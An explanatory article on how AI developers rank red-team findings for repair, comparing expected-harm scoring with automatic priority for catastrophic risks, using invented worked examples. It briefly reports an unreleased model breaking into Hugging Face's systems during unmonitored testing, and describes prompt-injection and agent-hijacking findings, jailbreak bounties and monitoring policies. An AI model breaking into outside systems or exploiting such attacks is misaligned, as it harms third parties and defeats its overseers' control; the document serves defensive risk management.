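# Ranking AI safety fixes: expected harm or automatic priority for catastrophic risks

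## How red-team findings come to compete for repair

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. In artificial intelligence, a red team is a group of people, or a program, that tries to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as helping with a weapon, encouraging a user to self-harm or leaking private data. Each fault that the red team demonstrates and reports is a *finding*. A *fix* is any change that removes or reduces a finding, such as further training, a new filter or a limit on who has access.

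Red teams report more findings than developers can fix at once, so someone has to rank them. The dispute over that ranking mainly concerns two kinds of harm. A *catastrophic finding* is one that could contribute to mass death or comparable damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. It may need to be ranked before anyone has seen it cause harm. A *frequent harm* does limited damage in each case but occurs often, as when a chatbot handles conversations about self-harm badly or spreads false information.

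### How findings arise

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, ran between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts with the real-world harm that could result and works backwards to how it could happen. It chooses its targets according to what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with only rudimentary knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons may need no testing for that danger. A model that summarises patient records needs more scrutiny than the same model in a creative-writing tool.

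For each finding, the red-teamers record the system, the person they were imitating, the steps they took, the weakness behind the failure and the likely impact. The person need not be an attacker. In one series of tests, red-teamers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm, to see how a chatbot replied. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user meets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, yet they say most safety research assumes an attacker. This matters for ranking because a fault that needs no attacker can affect anyone who uses the product normally.

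Harmful content is also harder to grade than a conventional software flaw, which engineers can usually reproduce, explain and rate fairly easily. A red team may have one prompt that produced a harmful answer but not know how often it would work again, why it worked, or which other wordings would do the same. Whether the answer counts as harmful can be a matter of judgement. Repeating a prompt helps show how often it works. When the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, it submitted each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand.

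The red team's job ends at that point. At Microsoft it only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes, so those teams depend on the record. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and the company's security response centre, which covers more than AI, processed over 11,000 submissions that year.

### From discovery to fix

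A case from July 2025 shows how a finding moves from discovery to repair. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI discovered two security flaws and at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. Further analysis showed that, combined with another weakness, the flaws could let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

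The assessed severity of this finding rose sharply between discovery and report, although the software had not changed. A first rating can be badly wrong, and a developer who had ranked the two flaws by CAISI's first impression would have put them near the bottom of the repair queue.

Next, the failure usually has to be reproduced so that the developer knows it was not a fluke. In OpenAI's (2026) public safety bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, an attack that hijacks a user's agent must succeed at least 50% of the time to qualify. This threshold filters out noise, but it would also exclude a serious fault that appears in one attempt out of ten.

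The next step is to rate the finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that records each finding with the evidence, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, and one of five severity grades from "Info" to "Critical". The grade depends partly on the score and partly on the category of harm, so the category affects the grade before anyone debates priorities.

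Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe an automated system that converts ratings into a review priority, from P0 (most urgent) to P3. A judging model rates severity, "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads) and reproducibility from 1 to 5, and its own confidence from 0 to 1, which the system rescales to a maximum of 5. In their experiments, severity carries 35% of the weight, blast radius 25% and the other two 20% each. A total of at least 4.2 out of 5 earns P0, and at least 3.2 earns P1. So a finding with the lowest mark for reproducibility and top marks elsewhere scores exactly 4.2 and earns P0, while one with the lowest mark for severity and top marks elsewhere scores 3.6 and earns P1. Zhang and colleagues offer these weights as one possible policy, which a developer can change. They also report that different judging models agreed well on whether a test had failed and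 less well on the risk score.

In the last step, each finding is assigned to a fix, and the type of fix varies. Starting in May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. According to OpenAI, some reports led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how the company enforces its usage policies, and some to further training of the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. UK AISI then attacked the strengthened version, and the cycle repeated. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool for the same stage, RAMPART, which turns red-team findings into tests that developers can repeat as the system changes.

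### Severity, likelihood and prevalence

Arguments about which faults to repair first often go wrong because people use "risk" to mean different quantities. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the fault caused it once. *Likelihood* is the probability that the fault will cause harm within a stated period, such as the coming year. *Prevalence* is the share of real use in which the fault appears. *Expected harm* combines severity and likelihood by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

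A developer can estimate a fault's prevalence in use so far from records of real conversations, but has to forecast its likelihood. A fault with a prevalence of zero can have a likelihood well above zero, for example because the model came out last week or because the people who would exploit the fault have not yet found it.

The failure rate in a red-team test is different from the failure rate in real use. CAISI's attack succeeded in about half of its attempts, but a developer cannot infer from this how many real users had met such an attack. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. Their system deliberately concentrates its tests where it has already found weaknesses, so its failure rates reflect how it searched and cannot be used to estimate prevalence.

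Ranking faults by prevalence can put a trivial one ahead of a dangerous one, as two cases from OpenAI show. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of filling its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and employees and users kept noticing it in later models. The habit was widespread enough to annoy people, but its severity was close to nil. OpenAI's red-teaming program for its Atlas browser looks for attacks on the browser's agent, which can click and type with the user's own access. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the aim as patching such attacks "before they’re weaponized in the wild". A successful attack could do a user real damage, yet if the program works as intended, its prevalence at the time of repair is zero.

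### Why developers cannot fix everything at once

Some fixes take a day, but others have to wait for the next training run, as happened with the goblins. OpenAI had already begun to train GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, a training reward that favoured such metaphors. The new model came out of training with the habit, and OpenAI added a written instruction as a stopgap in Codex, its coding product.

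Specialist time is scarce too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but that only subject experts can accurately assess replies in medicine, cybersecurity and CBRN. Users' tolerance for unnecessary refusals is also limited, and fixes compete for it because every filter that blocks more dangerous requests tends to block some harmless ones as well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that trying to close one gap after another can leave a model so cautious that it declines legitimate requests such as medical questions.

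### Three answers to the question of order

Suppose a developer has four open findings and can work on one at a time. The queue is invented, but developers will recognise its contents:

- **A:** the model can give help with a biological weapon. Nobody has seen this in real use.
- **B:** the model responds badly in some conversations about self-harm. This happens in a small share of real use.
- **C:** the model produces false information, and does so often.
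- **D:** the model can be brought to insult people, which is common and mostly trivial.

One rule ranks findings by expected harm, so A comes first only if its probability times its harm is higher than that of every other finding. The rival rule, *categorical priority*, puts A first because of the kind of harm it could cause, however often it has been observed. A third rule puts harm that is already occurring before harm that is only possible, so B comes first, probably followed by C.

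These positions can lead to the same choice in practice. Someone who ranks by expected harm may put A first because the possible death toll is so large, or B first because the injuries are so well documented. The positions diverge when the estimates for A are too weak to show which should come first. Under the first rule, the developer still needs an estimate of expected harm. Under the second it doesn't, and under the third it puts its effort into protecting people it already knows are at risk.

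### Release rules and repair rules

Most published safety policies set a *release rule* for whether a developer may train a model further or put it on the market, rather than a *repair rule* for which of several known faults the engineers work on next. The same finding can inform both decisions. For example, Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission lists red teaming among the exercises that inform both mitigations and the decision whether to deploy.

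In the usual release rule, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, the developer first tests whether the model has abilities that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with CBRN weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This decision applies to the model as a whole, so a model can pass with a long list of unresolved findings, and the rule doesn't rank them. A repair rule has to compare the findings with one another, and engineers need it just as much a year after release.

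Release rules affect repairs indirectly, since a fault that blocks a launch gets attention quickly. The technology publication VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts before ChatGPT Agent launched, that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers deployed fixes before release. Such a threshold divides findings into two groups but doesn't rank the findings within each group, and engineers have less reason to act on it once the product is out.

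Explicit repair rules are harder to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for having a mechanism to feed red-team findings into its risk modelling, and 25% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. The reviewers saw an implicit preference for severe harms but none for probable ones, and they saw no sign that the developer scored severity or probability.

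Microsoft's published repair rule for its ordinary online services is to "always prioritize fixing important and critical severity issues". The company uses the same severity grades for security flaws in AI systems, adjusting somewhat for how easily an attacker could exploit them. But the rule can't be applied to faults in what a model writes, because Microsoft's classification for AI systems marks these content issues only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". The classification table lists all four kinds of fault in the invented queue (CBRN content, self-harm, false information and offensive language) without ranking them.

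OpenAI draws a similar line. Its policy on security vulnerabilities provides for an assessment of impact and severity but excludes unsafe model behaviour, which goes to other channels. OpenAI values some of these findings more than others. Its public bounty rejects reports whose only result is rude language, while a standing private programme pays $50,000 for a universal *jailbreak* in biology, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards across many harmful requests. These rewards influence what outsiders look for, but they do not determine which of two confirmed findings an engineer should repair first.

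## The case for ranking by expected harm

The aim of this rule is to prevent as much harm as possible with each week of engineering time. A developer who follows it estimates how much harm each finding causes in a year, how much of that harm the fix would remove, and how much work the fix would take. For a fault that shows up in ordinary use, the calculation is:

*priority = (cases per year × failure rate × harm per failure × share of harm removed) ÷ cost of the fix*

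A case is one occasion on which the fault could appear, such as a conversation about self-harm, and the failure rate is the share of cases in which it does appear. A single catastrophe offers no stream of cases to count, so an annual probability takes the place of the first two terms:

*priority = (annual probability × harm × share of harm removed) ÷ cost of the fix*

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk in much the same way, multiplying how often someone sets a chain of events in motion by the probability that the whole chain follows and by the harm at the end. Dividing that risk by cost gives an order of work. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes cost through a "risk budget", which requires measuring how far each safeguard lowers the risk and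 what it costs. Its example, with arbitrary numbers, is a safeguard that cuts the extraction of harmful answers by 10% for $500,000. Developers could choose any mix of safeguards that brought the risk down to a level society accepts, though a repair queue would still need an order after that point.

### The four findings worked through

The figures below for the four-finding queue are invented, and each fix is assumed to remove all the harm from its finding. "Expected deaths" means the average over many years.

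| Finding | Invented inputs | Expected deaths a year | Weeks to fix | Expected deaths prevented a year, per week of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: biological weapons help | 1 in 100,000 chance a year of 1,000,000 deaths | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| B: self-harm conversations | 1,000,000 conversations, 1% fail, 1 death per 1,000 failures | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| C: false information | 50,000,000 false answers, each as bad as one ten-millionth of a death | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
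| D: insults | total harm worth 0.02 deaths | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

A and B each cause 10 expected deaths a year, but B kills about ten people every year, while A kills nobody in almost every year. They are equally bad under the rule, and B goes first only because its fix takes a third of the time. The full order is B, A, C, D. D is last even though its fix is the quickest, because a week spent on D prevents a fiftieth as much expected harm as a week spent on B.

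Suppose the developer has 30 weeks before it replaces the model. It can either fix B and C, which prevents 15 expected deaths a year, or fix A, which prevents 10. Ranking by the ratio leads it to fix B and C, the better choice.

The result depends heavily on A's probability. Fixing A prevents more expected deaths per week of work than fixing B once that probability passes 3 in 100,000 a year. At 2 in 100,000, B still ranks higher, so a developer who works down the list fixes B, finds that A no longer fits into the remaining 20 weeks, and fixes C. That prevents 15 expected deaths a year, but fixing A alone would have prevented 20. Ranking by deaths prevented per week fails here because doing two-thirds of the work on A may prevent nothing. With a fixed deadline, the developer should compare whole sets of fixes that can be finished in time. Fixing A alone then prevents more expected deaths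 than fixing B and C if A's probability is above 1.5 in 100,000 a year.

If the developer will fix both A and B and has to decide only the order, the ratio is a good guide again. At 2 in 100,000, fixing B first leaves about 17 expected deaths over the 40 weeks of work, against about 19 if A goes first, because delaying A by ten weeks adds fewer expected deaths than delaying B by thirty.

### Why supporters want numbers

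Supporters value a common scale. Without one, a meeting about A and B has to weigh "catastrophic" against "widespread" with no way to convert between them. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers let people compare AI risks with each other and with better-studied risks in other industries, and the first use they list for their method is deciding where to put scarce mitigation effort. Aviation and nuclear power already use numerical risk limits. US aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 aircraft-years. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable", according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues in *Open Problems in Frontier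 AI Risk Management* (2026).

Red teams usually measure the share of attacks that succeed, which has no such scale because an insult and a weapon recipe each count as one success. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) partly fixes this by weighting each harmful answer as one-third, two-thirds or one for low, medium or high severity, and adjusting for disclaimers and for how far the judges agree. Weights like these may suit a single industry, but they leave out prevalence and could not rank the four findings, where the harm from one failure runs from a ten-millionth of a death to a million deaths.

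Ranking by likelihood alone would be no better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed one developer's framework that focuses its security work on "risks that have a high likelihood of occurring". The review gave the framework 75% for putting severe and probable risks first, because it also assesses severity, but 0% for having a defined method of risk modelling. The review also wanted the developer to publish more detail on its likelihood and severity scores. A developer can endorse ranking by expected harm in principle and still lack the estimates needed to do it.

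Another argument for ranking by expected harm is that the order changes when the facts do. If B's traffic triples, its priority triples. If engineers find that the 30-week fix for A would remove only a tenth of the danger, because attackers could easily get around it, A falls from 0.33 to 0.03 and drops behind C. A rule based only on the kind of harm would keep A first in both cases. Modelling each step from fault to harm can also show where a fix would help most. Murray and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the steps that limit an entire line of attack, because safeguards are most effective there.

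Numerical estimates also make assumptions easier to challenge. Two engineers who disagree about whether A or B should come first may find that they agree on the death toll and differ only on the probability. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast that a model will "significantly" increase harm is hard to refute. If the forecast is a tenfold rise in damage, and yearly figures gathered in a consistent way show no rise, the forecasters have to revisit their estimates. This check works well for harms that occur every year but does little for A, because a developer who had put the probability a hundred times too low would still most likely go a decade without seeing the catastrophe.

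### Probabilistic risk assessment, from reactors to AI

To put a number on something like A, supporters borrow methods from industries that had to estimate the likelihood of disasters before one had happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), this was the first large-scale use of two techniques for estimating the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An *event tree* starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Engineers estimate a probability for each event in the trees and combine them. This general approach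 is called *probabilistic risk assessment*.

It works best when engineers know in advance how the parts can fail. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor assumption for language models, which operate in open-ended settings, reach answers in ways that are hard to inspect, and make errors that can pass for correct answers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

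Their adaptation keeps the step-by-step reasoning but drops exact probabilities. Assessors trace a path from a feature of the AI system, such as its knowledge of biochemistry, to a harm in the world, and estimate the likelihood of each step. In simplified form, they multiply the probability that the capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that such misuse causes harm. For finding A, a red team has already demonstrated the capability, so the first probability is close to 1. If the chance of serious misuse in a given year were 1 in 1,000, and the chance that such misuse led to mass death were 1 in 100, the product would be the 1 in 100,000 in the table.

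The assessors then rate the scenario's severity and likelihood. The six severity levels range from at least one death to at least 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents in money, lost jobs and environmental damage. At the lowest level, one death is treated as roughly equivalent to $10 million of damage or 300 people out of work for a year. Most of the nine likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. A grid converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors must also record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. When several scenarios concern the same group of system features, the summary shows the highest risk level, so that milder scenarios don't lower the rating of a severe one. Teams that still disagree after comparing their reasons also use the highest estimate.

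The bands are too coarse to rank the invented queue fully. A, B and C all come out at risk level 4, and D is too small for the scale. B and C reach level 4 because their yearly totals, though in the lowest severity band, are nearly certain. A scenario with a million deaths stays at level 4 for any annual probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, which means anywhere from 1 to 100 expected deaths a year. The grid also gives the largest disasters more weight than expected harm alone would. A 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths is only 5 expected deaths, yet it scores 6. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the bands to describe the risks of a whole system, and a developer could use them to clear trivial findings out of a long list. Ranking the remaining findings requires finer estimates and the cost of each fix.

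Murray and colleagues try to make finer estimates, and have tested their method mostly on cyberattacks. They split each type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts about *uplift*, meaning what the model adds to the attackers' abilities. For each quantity, the experts give a most likely value and a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws one value from each range, calculates the total damage, and repeats the process many times. This produces a probability distribution of total damage.

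*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine attack scenarios. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios, but only one expert with relevant knowledge reviewed each baseline, which is little checking for figures that the rest of the model depends on. The method is also slow. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of expertise, which is too long when dozens of findings are waiting. They have therefore tried using language models in place of the experts. When they based the estimates on two different tests of similar skills, the results stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they may still be inaccurate.

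The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### Which harms the numbers suit

Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers as categories "based on expected harm", each tied in advance to particular safeguards. They want numerical estimates wherever the evidence allows. Cybersecurity is their best candidate because it has an established baseline, many victims already report attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones, so forecasters can correct their estimates. For other risks, they think the margins of error are unacceptably large. The severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so widely, and damage to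 fundamental rights or to the information environment seems to them "inherently qualitative".

In those areas they would have developers describe representative harmful scenarios and set the tiers by how far each has come true. Where that is impossible, they would base the tiers on what the model can do. These tiers can help developers decide whether to release a model, but they don't show whether a week spent reducing false information does more good than a week spent reducing help with weapons.

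The Oxford memo gives reason to doubt that frequent harms are as measurable as people often assume when they contrast them with guesses about catastrophes. False information is the most frequent harm in the queue apart from insults, and a developer can estimate the number of false answers fairly well from a sample. But the claim that each one is as bad as a ten-millionth of a death is a guess, and C overtakes A if the true figure is more than a third higher. B has a milder form of the same problem, because the developer can count conversations that went badly but has to infer how many deaths they caused among people who were already at risk.

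Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, which would put a borderline system in the higher tier. The buffer should grow with the measurement error and the severity of the tier. A developer who applied this idea to a repair queue would treat A as somewhat more probable than the best estimate suggests. That may be sensible, but it adds caution on top of expected harm. The developer should record the two separately so that others can see how much each contributes to the ranking.

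Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful about weighing everything in one calculation. They accept the definition of risk in safety standards, which is based on severity and likelihood. But they judge cost–benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. They list robust decision making as one alternative, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. They note that its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

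### The charge of false precision

The most common complaint is that a figure such as 1 in 100,000 looks like a measurement but is an opinion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different fields or allocate resources. Ranking a weapons finding against a self-harm finding involves both uses. The experts who supply the numbers also have biases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that an expert may overestimate a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk relative to more common risks that attract less attention. In this queue, that bias would inflate the estimate for A.

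Supporters can reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. A manager who ranks B above A without a calculation is still judging A's probability, but colleagues cannot examine that judgement. The better remedy is to report a range for each estimate, along with its *break-even value*, the value at which the ranking would change.

For A and B, the break-even value is the 3 in 100,000 worked out above. If every plausible estimate of A's probability is below that, B ranks above A per week of work, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the true probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. If A's probability is held at 1 in 100,000, B stays ahead as long as at least one failed conversation in 3,000 leads to a death, so the original estimate of one in 1,000 could be three times too high without changing the order. The order of A and C is much less secure, and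 a developer should not be confident in it.

When the range includes the break-even value, the developer has to average across the range, which can change the ranking. Suppose it thinks A's annual probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000. The middle value is still 1 in 100,000, but the average is 3.7 in 100,000 because the highest value outweighs the other two. That makes 37 expected deaths a year, or 1.23 per week of work, and A moves ahead of B. A developer who enters only its middle guess can therefore mean to rank by expected harm and still put the fixes in the wrong order.

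In this case it would also be worth finding out more before starting a 30-week project, since A deserves first place only if the highest of the three values is correct. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find where further testing would be most useful, through a *sensitivity analysis*, which varies the inputs to see which of them most affects the result.

Ranges do not protect against errors in the structure of the calculation. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Five inputs can be linked in 10 pairs, and ten inputs in 45. If an attack has three steps and one would-be attacker in ten can manage each of them, multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in 1,000. But someone skilled enough for the first step is probably better than average at the others. If that person has an even chance at each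 remaining step, the answer is 1 in 40, which is 25 times higher. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. They do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, although they expect easier attacks to attract more attackers.

They also acknowledge a weakness that matters for catastrophic findings. Their ranges cover uncertainty about the average outcome but not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably underestimates the risk when a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. Their scenarios lean towards kinds of attack that have been common in the past, a choice they defend for a forecast of the next 12 months. They recommend a separate model for the extreme cases.

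## The case for putting catastrophic findings first

Supporters of categorical priority take those extreme cases out of the calculation. They think the kind of harm is reason enough for engineers to start fixing finding A, the help with a biological weapon, even if the developer hasn't shown that it is likely to kill people this year. The effect on the other findings depends on what "catastrophic risks first" means, and it can mean at least four things.

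### Four forms of the rule

A *bar on release* keeps a model off the market while a catastrophic finding is open. If the red team reports A before launch, the developer must fix or contain it first, but B, C and D don't delay the launch. Limiting access can be enough to contain A, so the developer may not have to finish the 30-week fix before release. In November 2026 OpenAI gave its highest danger rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and still released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. A total ban would have given up that benefit. If the red team reports A after launch, the bar has no effect until the next model is due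 for release, unless the rule also covers withdrawal.

The other three forms apply to the repair queue. A *severity floor* gives A a minimum rank, such as second place, whatever its estimated probability. A *reserved share* sets aside part of the engineers' time for catastrophic findings. *Lexical priority* puts A before everything else, no matter how much harm from less severe problems builds up in the meantime.

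At the probability used earlier, A already ranks second, so a floor at second place would change nothing. If the developer instead puts the annual probability of a million deaths at 1 in 1,000,000, A causes one expected death a year and ranks third, behind B and C. The table covers one team's 61 weeks of work, during which the model stays in use. The team always finishes D last, in week 61. The last two columns give the expected deaths over that period, first if the developer's estimate is right and then if the true probability is 1 in 10,000.

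| Rule | A fixed in week | B fixed in week | C fixed in week | Expected deaths if the estimate is right | Expected deaths if it is 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 60 | 10 | 30 | 6.0 | 120 |
| Floor at second place | 40 | 10 | 60 | 8.5 | 85 |
| A quarter of time reserved | 60 | 13 | 40 | 7.6 | 122 |
| Lexical priority | 30 | 40 | 60 | 14.1 | 71 |

The floor works like insurance. It adds 2.5 expected deaths if the estimate is right and prevents about 36 if the estimate is a hundred times too low. Lexical priority prevents about 49 if the estimate is that far off, but adds 8 if it is right, mainly because B stays open for an extra 30 weeks.

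Here the reserved share slows down B and C without finishing A any sooner, but it helps when new findings keep arriving. If the red team always has another frequent harm that outranks A, a developer who ranks by expected harm never gets to A, while one who reserves a quarter of the team's time for catastrophic findings finishes it in 120 weeks. Under lexical priority, nobody ever starts on B if catastrophic findings arrive as fast as engineers can fix them.

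A developer that ranks by expected harm could get the floor's protection without adopting one. If it assigned even a 7% chance to the higher probability being right and averaged correctly, A would move ahead of C. So the floor helps only if the developer's estimates are worse than it realises. The main arguments for categorical priority are reasons to expect this overconfidence and reasons it would do so much harm.

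### Late fixes and missing feedback

A late fix achieves less for A than for B, although deaths from either are irreversible. If engineers fix B ten weeks late, everyone who talks to the model afterwards is still safer. But if they fix A the day after a capable attacker has copied the answers, that attacker still has the instructions, and harm may follow months later that no change to the model can prevent. A developer who waits for evidence of harm before starting on A will therefore start too late. A million deaths at once may also be worse than a million separate deaths, because they could overwhelm the hospitals and public services that would normally limit the damage.

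A developer who misjudges a frequent harm can also discover the error from a few months of records, but the first clear evidence that the estimate for A was too low could be the catastrophe.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support. During testing in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the highest-risk work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but this serious incident happened elsewhere.

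Afterwards OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a set level of capability. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This trial and error worked tolerably well because the damage was limited. The case shows that a leading developer can misjudge where the danger lies. It doesn't show that developers underestimate biological misuse in particular, and a developer could just as easily overestimate it.

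Misuse of A may also begin suddenly. Its prevalence may be zero until someone publishes a universal jailbreak, after which anyone who can paste a prompt can try it. If the developer starts a 30-week fix that day, the fault stays open for 30 weeks. A developer can watch B grow, by contrast, because it grows roughly in line with the number of people who discuss self-harm with the model.

This argument is strongest when the fix is slow and the developer has no stopgap. If engineers can block a published prompt within hours, or suspend the accounts that use it, misuse that starts suddenly is less dangerous. It would then make sense to build the stopgap first and queue the slow fix with the others. No such stopgap exists for a model whose weights (the files that contain the trained model) anyone can download, because the developer can't change copies that other people hold.

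### Pressure on the estimates

With the original figures, A ranks above B per week of work once its annual probability passes 3 in 100,000. Whether a 30-week project comes first therefore depends on whether the true figure is 2 or 4 in 100,000, which no available data could settle. A manager with a launch date has a reason to choose the lower number, and nobody could prove it wrong. Under a fixed rule, the manager would have to argue that help with a biological weapon is not a catastrophic finding, which is much harder.

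A fixed rule can also shift the burden of proof. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That doubt was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had concluded on 1 September, after more tests, that Astra did meet the "Critical" threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, the stricter controls would have come more than three weeks later.

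Under a fixed rule, though, the pressure shifts to how the rule is worded. OpenAI's policy calls for halting further development of a Critical model only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and on 18 August some Astra training was continuing under the new controls. The company also decides when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

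A developer can also rewrite the rule. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed conditions for halting development among the elements that company policies shared. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

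This weakens the claim that fixed rules resist pressure, but the claim is still partly true. Anthropic had to change its policy in public, and journalists noticed. They would not notice an engineer lowering a probability from 4 to 2 in 100,000 in an internal spreadsheet. This advantage depends on the rule being published, because a severity floor that exists only in an internal document would be nearly as easy to change as the estimate.

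### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, developed a general version of this case for problems such as climate change and terrorism. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposes a *catastrophic harm precautionary principle*, under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come now and its benefits come much later. And sometimes regulators face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

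Only the last of these reasons departs in principle from ranking by expected harm. A person who fails to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophe needs to calculate it properly. Sunstein's point about delay concerns the incentives of the people who do the calculation.

He is also a well-known critic of stronger precautionary principles. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that a rule of avoiding every possible harm would forbid every course of action, including precautions, which carry risks of their own. In the repair queue, for example, putting A first leaves B open for another 30 weeks, and people who talk to the model about self-harm bear that risk.

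In *Maximin* (2020) Sunstein sets out when regulators should go further and simply eliminate the worst of the worst cases. He considers this a terrible idea in general but attractive under four conditions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected harm is still large.
- The probability distribution has a "fat tail", so that extreme outcomes are more likely than they first appear.
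- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis may already support action under the first two conditions. Where the case for action rests on a fat tail or on missing probabilities, Sunstein is cautious about eliminating the danger if doing so would be very expensive or would sacrifice large benefits.

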